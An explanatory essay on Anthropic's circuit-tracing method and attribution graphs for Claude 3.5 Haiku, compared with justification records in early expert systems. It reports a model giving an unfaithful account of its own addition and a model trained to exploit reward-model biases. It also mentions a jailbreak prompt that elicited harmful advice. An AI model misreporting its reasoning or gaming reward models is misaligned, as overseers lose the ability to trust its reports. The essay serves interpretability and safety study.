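A ledger of claims can't show whether a model's stated reason is the real one, because the computation that produced the words took place inside the network. Anyone with a copy of the network can log every number it produces, which would make a far more complete trace than MYCIN's history tree, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Someone had to write "the current through R1" into EL before the program could give it a value, whereas nobody wrote the intermediate steps of a language model. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models learn their own strategies from data and that developers don't understand most of them.

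There are also too many dependencies. Almost every number in the network depends a little on very many earlier ones, so tracing an answer back would lead to the whole prompt and much of the network. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is an attempt to reduce these dependencies to a diagram that a person can read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

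### Features and the replacement model

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, processes the information at each token. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

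Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units, which they call features, each take input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The training penalises differences from the real MLPs' output and having many features active at once. As a result, only a few hundred of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active on a typical token, and researchers can often describe what a feature responds to, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They base these descriptions mainly on samples of text in which the feature is active.

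Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose outputs only approximate the original model's. For an 18-layer research model, on test prompts that excluded easy ones, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the MLPs' output with an error of 21.7%.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a corrected version called the local replacement model. It copies the original model's attention patterns and adds the missing amount back at every layer and token as an error term, so its output matches the original's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the outputs match because the error terms supply whatever the features fail to capture. The match therefore isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

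### How to compute an edge

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a simpler transcoder for each layer, splits w into three factors: the signal that s writes, the effect of the rest of the network on that signal, and the signal that t responds to.

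The method holds the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors the network uses to rescale its signals, so the inputs to a feature simply add up. With invented numbers, the inputs to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might look like this:

| Source | Activation | Connection | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
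| Error term | – | – | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the feature becomes active at a total of 1.5 or more, it is active here. Without the input from "Texas", the total would be 1.0 and the feature would be inactive.

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

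### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital, and these two groups together promote "Austin". There are also direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

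These links belong to the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

In their most persuasive test, they replaced the state. They ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that answer. Some replacements that were not US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fitted less well with the model's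 way of answering this question.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the right answer, 95, and the graph shows two main routes to it. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

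Ameisen and colleagues tested these routes by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept its estimate of the sum's size and added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they advise caution about reading such results too literally.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but training gave it a way of adding that no text described.

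The model's account is a sound argument that the answer is 95, like the proofs Weyhrauch wanted a program to write on request. But it is an unfaithful report of how the model got there. The suppression tests are good evidence that the model uses the two routes in the graph, but weaker evidence that it does no carrying, because the graph leaves out part of the computation.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is perhaps the closest thing here to one of EL's rules, because the model uses it in many settings. For example, the model uses it to give the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 came out in 1960, volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

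### A planned rhyme

Attribution graphs can also help explain why a model chose a particular step. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like". When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its next line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

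*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls this planning only if the model represents the word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes. The rabbit example meets both conditions. AMORD would have recorded such a goal as an entry beginning with SHOW, with a reason attached. In the neural network, researchers had to infer the goal from the features, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

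### Who chooses the units

In the early systems, a person chose the units of explanation before the program ran. MYCIN's builders defined facts such as "the organism is a rod", and the program used them both to reason and to answer questions. In an attribution graph, training determines the units, and people name them afterwards.

Researchers can mislabel features. Addition allows an unusually thorough check, because they can record what a feature does for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Using this check, Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in labels they had based on samples of text. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They suspect that they make worse mistakes with vaguer concepts such as refusal, where no complete check is possible.

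Features can also be narrower than the units people want. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. This is why they group features by hand. A programmer using Doyle's system also had to decide which details to combine, but started from statements whose meaning was already clear.

### Influence without inference

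A reader can check a justification record against a rule such as Ohm's law, but an edge in an attribution graph shows only that one node raised or lowered another's value on a particular prompt. The edge from Dallas to Austin could reflect a fact about Texas or just how often the two names appear together. A wrong answer has the same kind of graph as a right one, and the graph doesn't mark which step was wrong.

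Edges also vary in size, which makes them more like MYCIN's certainty factors than Doyle's links, which were either valid or not. But a small edge can matter a great deal, and a reader who looks only for the largest edges can miss it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to satisfy the known biases of the programs that scored its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When they asked it for the best ingredient to put in soup, its answer was "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed only weakly to that answer, less than features for cooking did, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to vegetables.

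### What is missing from the graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even in these they explained only a small fraction of what the model did. EL's records could also have gaps, but EL kept a record for every value it deduced.

Error terms account for much of what is missing. They feed into features but have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output started from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. The share from error terms can be much larger. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not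 trace what had caused the refusal.

The graph also does not explain the attention patterns, which the method simply copies. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking B as the correct answer, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

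The graph also leaves out inactive features, although an answer may depend on their being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but are suppressed by features for familiar names. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name turns them off. Doyle's system would have recorded this kind of dependence on an absence in the outlist. The researchers had to find the missing features by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

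Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues warn against using the method to certify that a model is safe. The method has exposed some hidden reasoning, but finding nothing alarming would be only modest evidence of safety.

### Suppressing a feature and withdrawing an assumption

In Doyle's system, the records determine exactly which beliefs the system stops accepting when someone withdraws an assumption. Suppressing a feature in a neural network is more like damaging part of a machine to see what changes. The effects vary in strength, and the graph only predicts them.

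The predictions are fairly good over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by the graph's estimate of how much one influenced the other, and compared this with how much the second changed when they removed the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

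The published interventions are also fairly lenient tests of the graph. The researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features, often pushed them to the negative of their normal activity instead of zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The method guarantees that some effects inside that range agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

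That switch also replaced one fact with another. A program with justification records had to run its rules again to find the consequences of such a change. A network runs in full for every token anyway, so researchers can replace Texas with California and see the consequence at once, even without a complete record of the reasons.

### Shortcuts that the transcoder adds

A cross-layer feature can contribute to the output of many later layers, so it can skip steps. Suppose a network computes X from the prompt in one layer and Y from X in the next. The transcoder could use a single feature that reads the prompt and writes the outputs of both layers. Every output would be correct, but the graph would not show that Y depended on X.

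*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates this in a small network whose true computation was known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features can encourage this, since one active feature is penalized less than two. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. In those models, transcoders that handle one layer at a time sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

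Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk. For a puzzle pairing Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with an unknown country, one-layer transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. The merged graph is shorter and easier to read, but it omitted the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which the one-layer version showed.

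If the transcoder tends to remove steps, the direct edges from Dallas to Austin are more doubtful than the step through Texas. That step appeared despite the tendency, and the Sacramento experiment supports it independently.

### Neurons, automatic labels and new targets

Anthropic released its tools in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and other researchers have since questioned whether the method needs transcoders. In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argued that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise" and built attribution graphs directly from neurons. A graph that includes every neuron has no error terms, but it is far too large to read. With 10 to 100 units active, one family of transcoders left less of the influence unexplained than neurons did, and another did not.

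Earlier evidence had favoured features more clearly. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work in which about 100 features explained most of how a small model matched verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. But the circuits those researchers interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, a measure of how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves. Whether features or neurons work better probably depends on the transcoder and the task.

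Other projects automate the labelling. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, objected that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people interpreting features ad hoc. Their system groups features by what affects them and what they affect, then has a language model write descriptions and tests how well these predict the features' behaviour. They used it to find groups that caused Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful advice in response to a prompt designed to get around its safeguards.

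In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. On questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. This could save researchers a lot of work, but grouping the nodes doesn't test whether the edges between them are faithful.

Researchers have also changed what the graph explains. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score of a probe instead of an output word. A probe is a simple formula that measures how strongly a concept is present in the network. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines only what changed when developers trained a model to reason, and traces the features that make it write "Wait" before reconsidering a step. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators and tests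 the graphs by removing individual sources from the original networks. The median rank correlation between the measured effects and the graphs' predictions ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across networks.

### Representations a model can put into words

Lindsey and colleagues expected to replace their method with a significantly different one. In July 2026, Anthropic published another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for the part of a model's internal activity that the model can put into words. They start from a comparison with people, who can describe a plan for a shopping trip, for example, but not how their brains recognise a face.

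The comparison comes from the theory of a global neuronal workspace, which Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed to explain conscious access in the brain. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) responded with *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the findings do not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

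For explanation, it is more useful to ask which parts of its computation a model could report accurately if asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it carried the 1, which suggests that it could not accurately report the routes it used for addition. A model may also leave out something it could have reported, so a way to read these representations directly would help researchers check its written reasoning. But a list of the concepts active in a model does not show how they depend on one another. For example, it could include Dallas, Texas and Austin without showing whether the model reached Austin through Texas.
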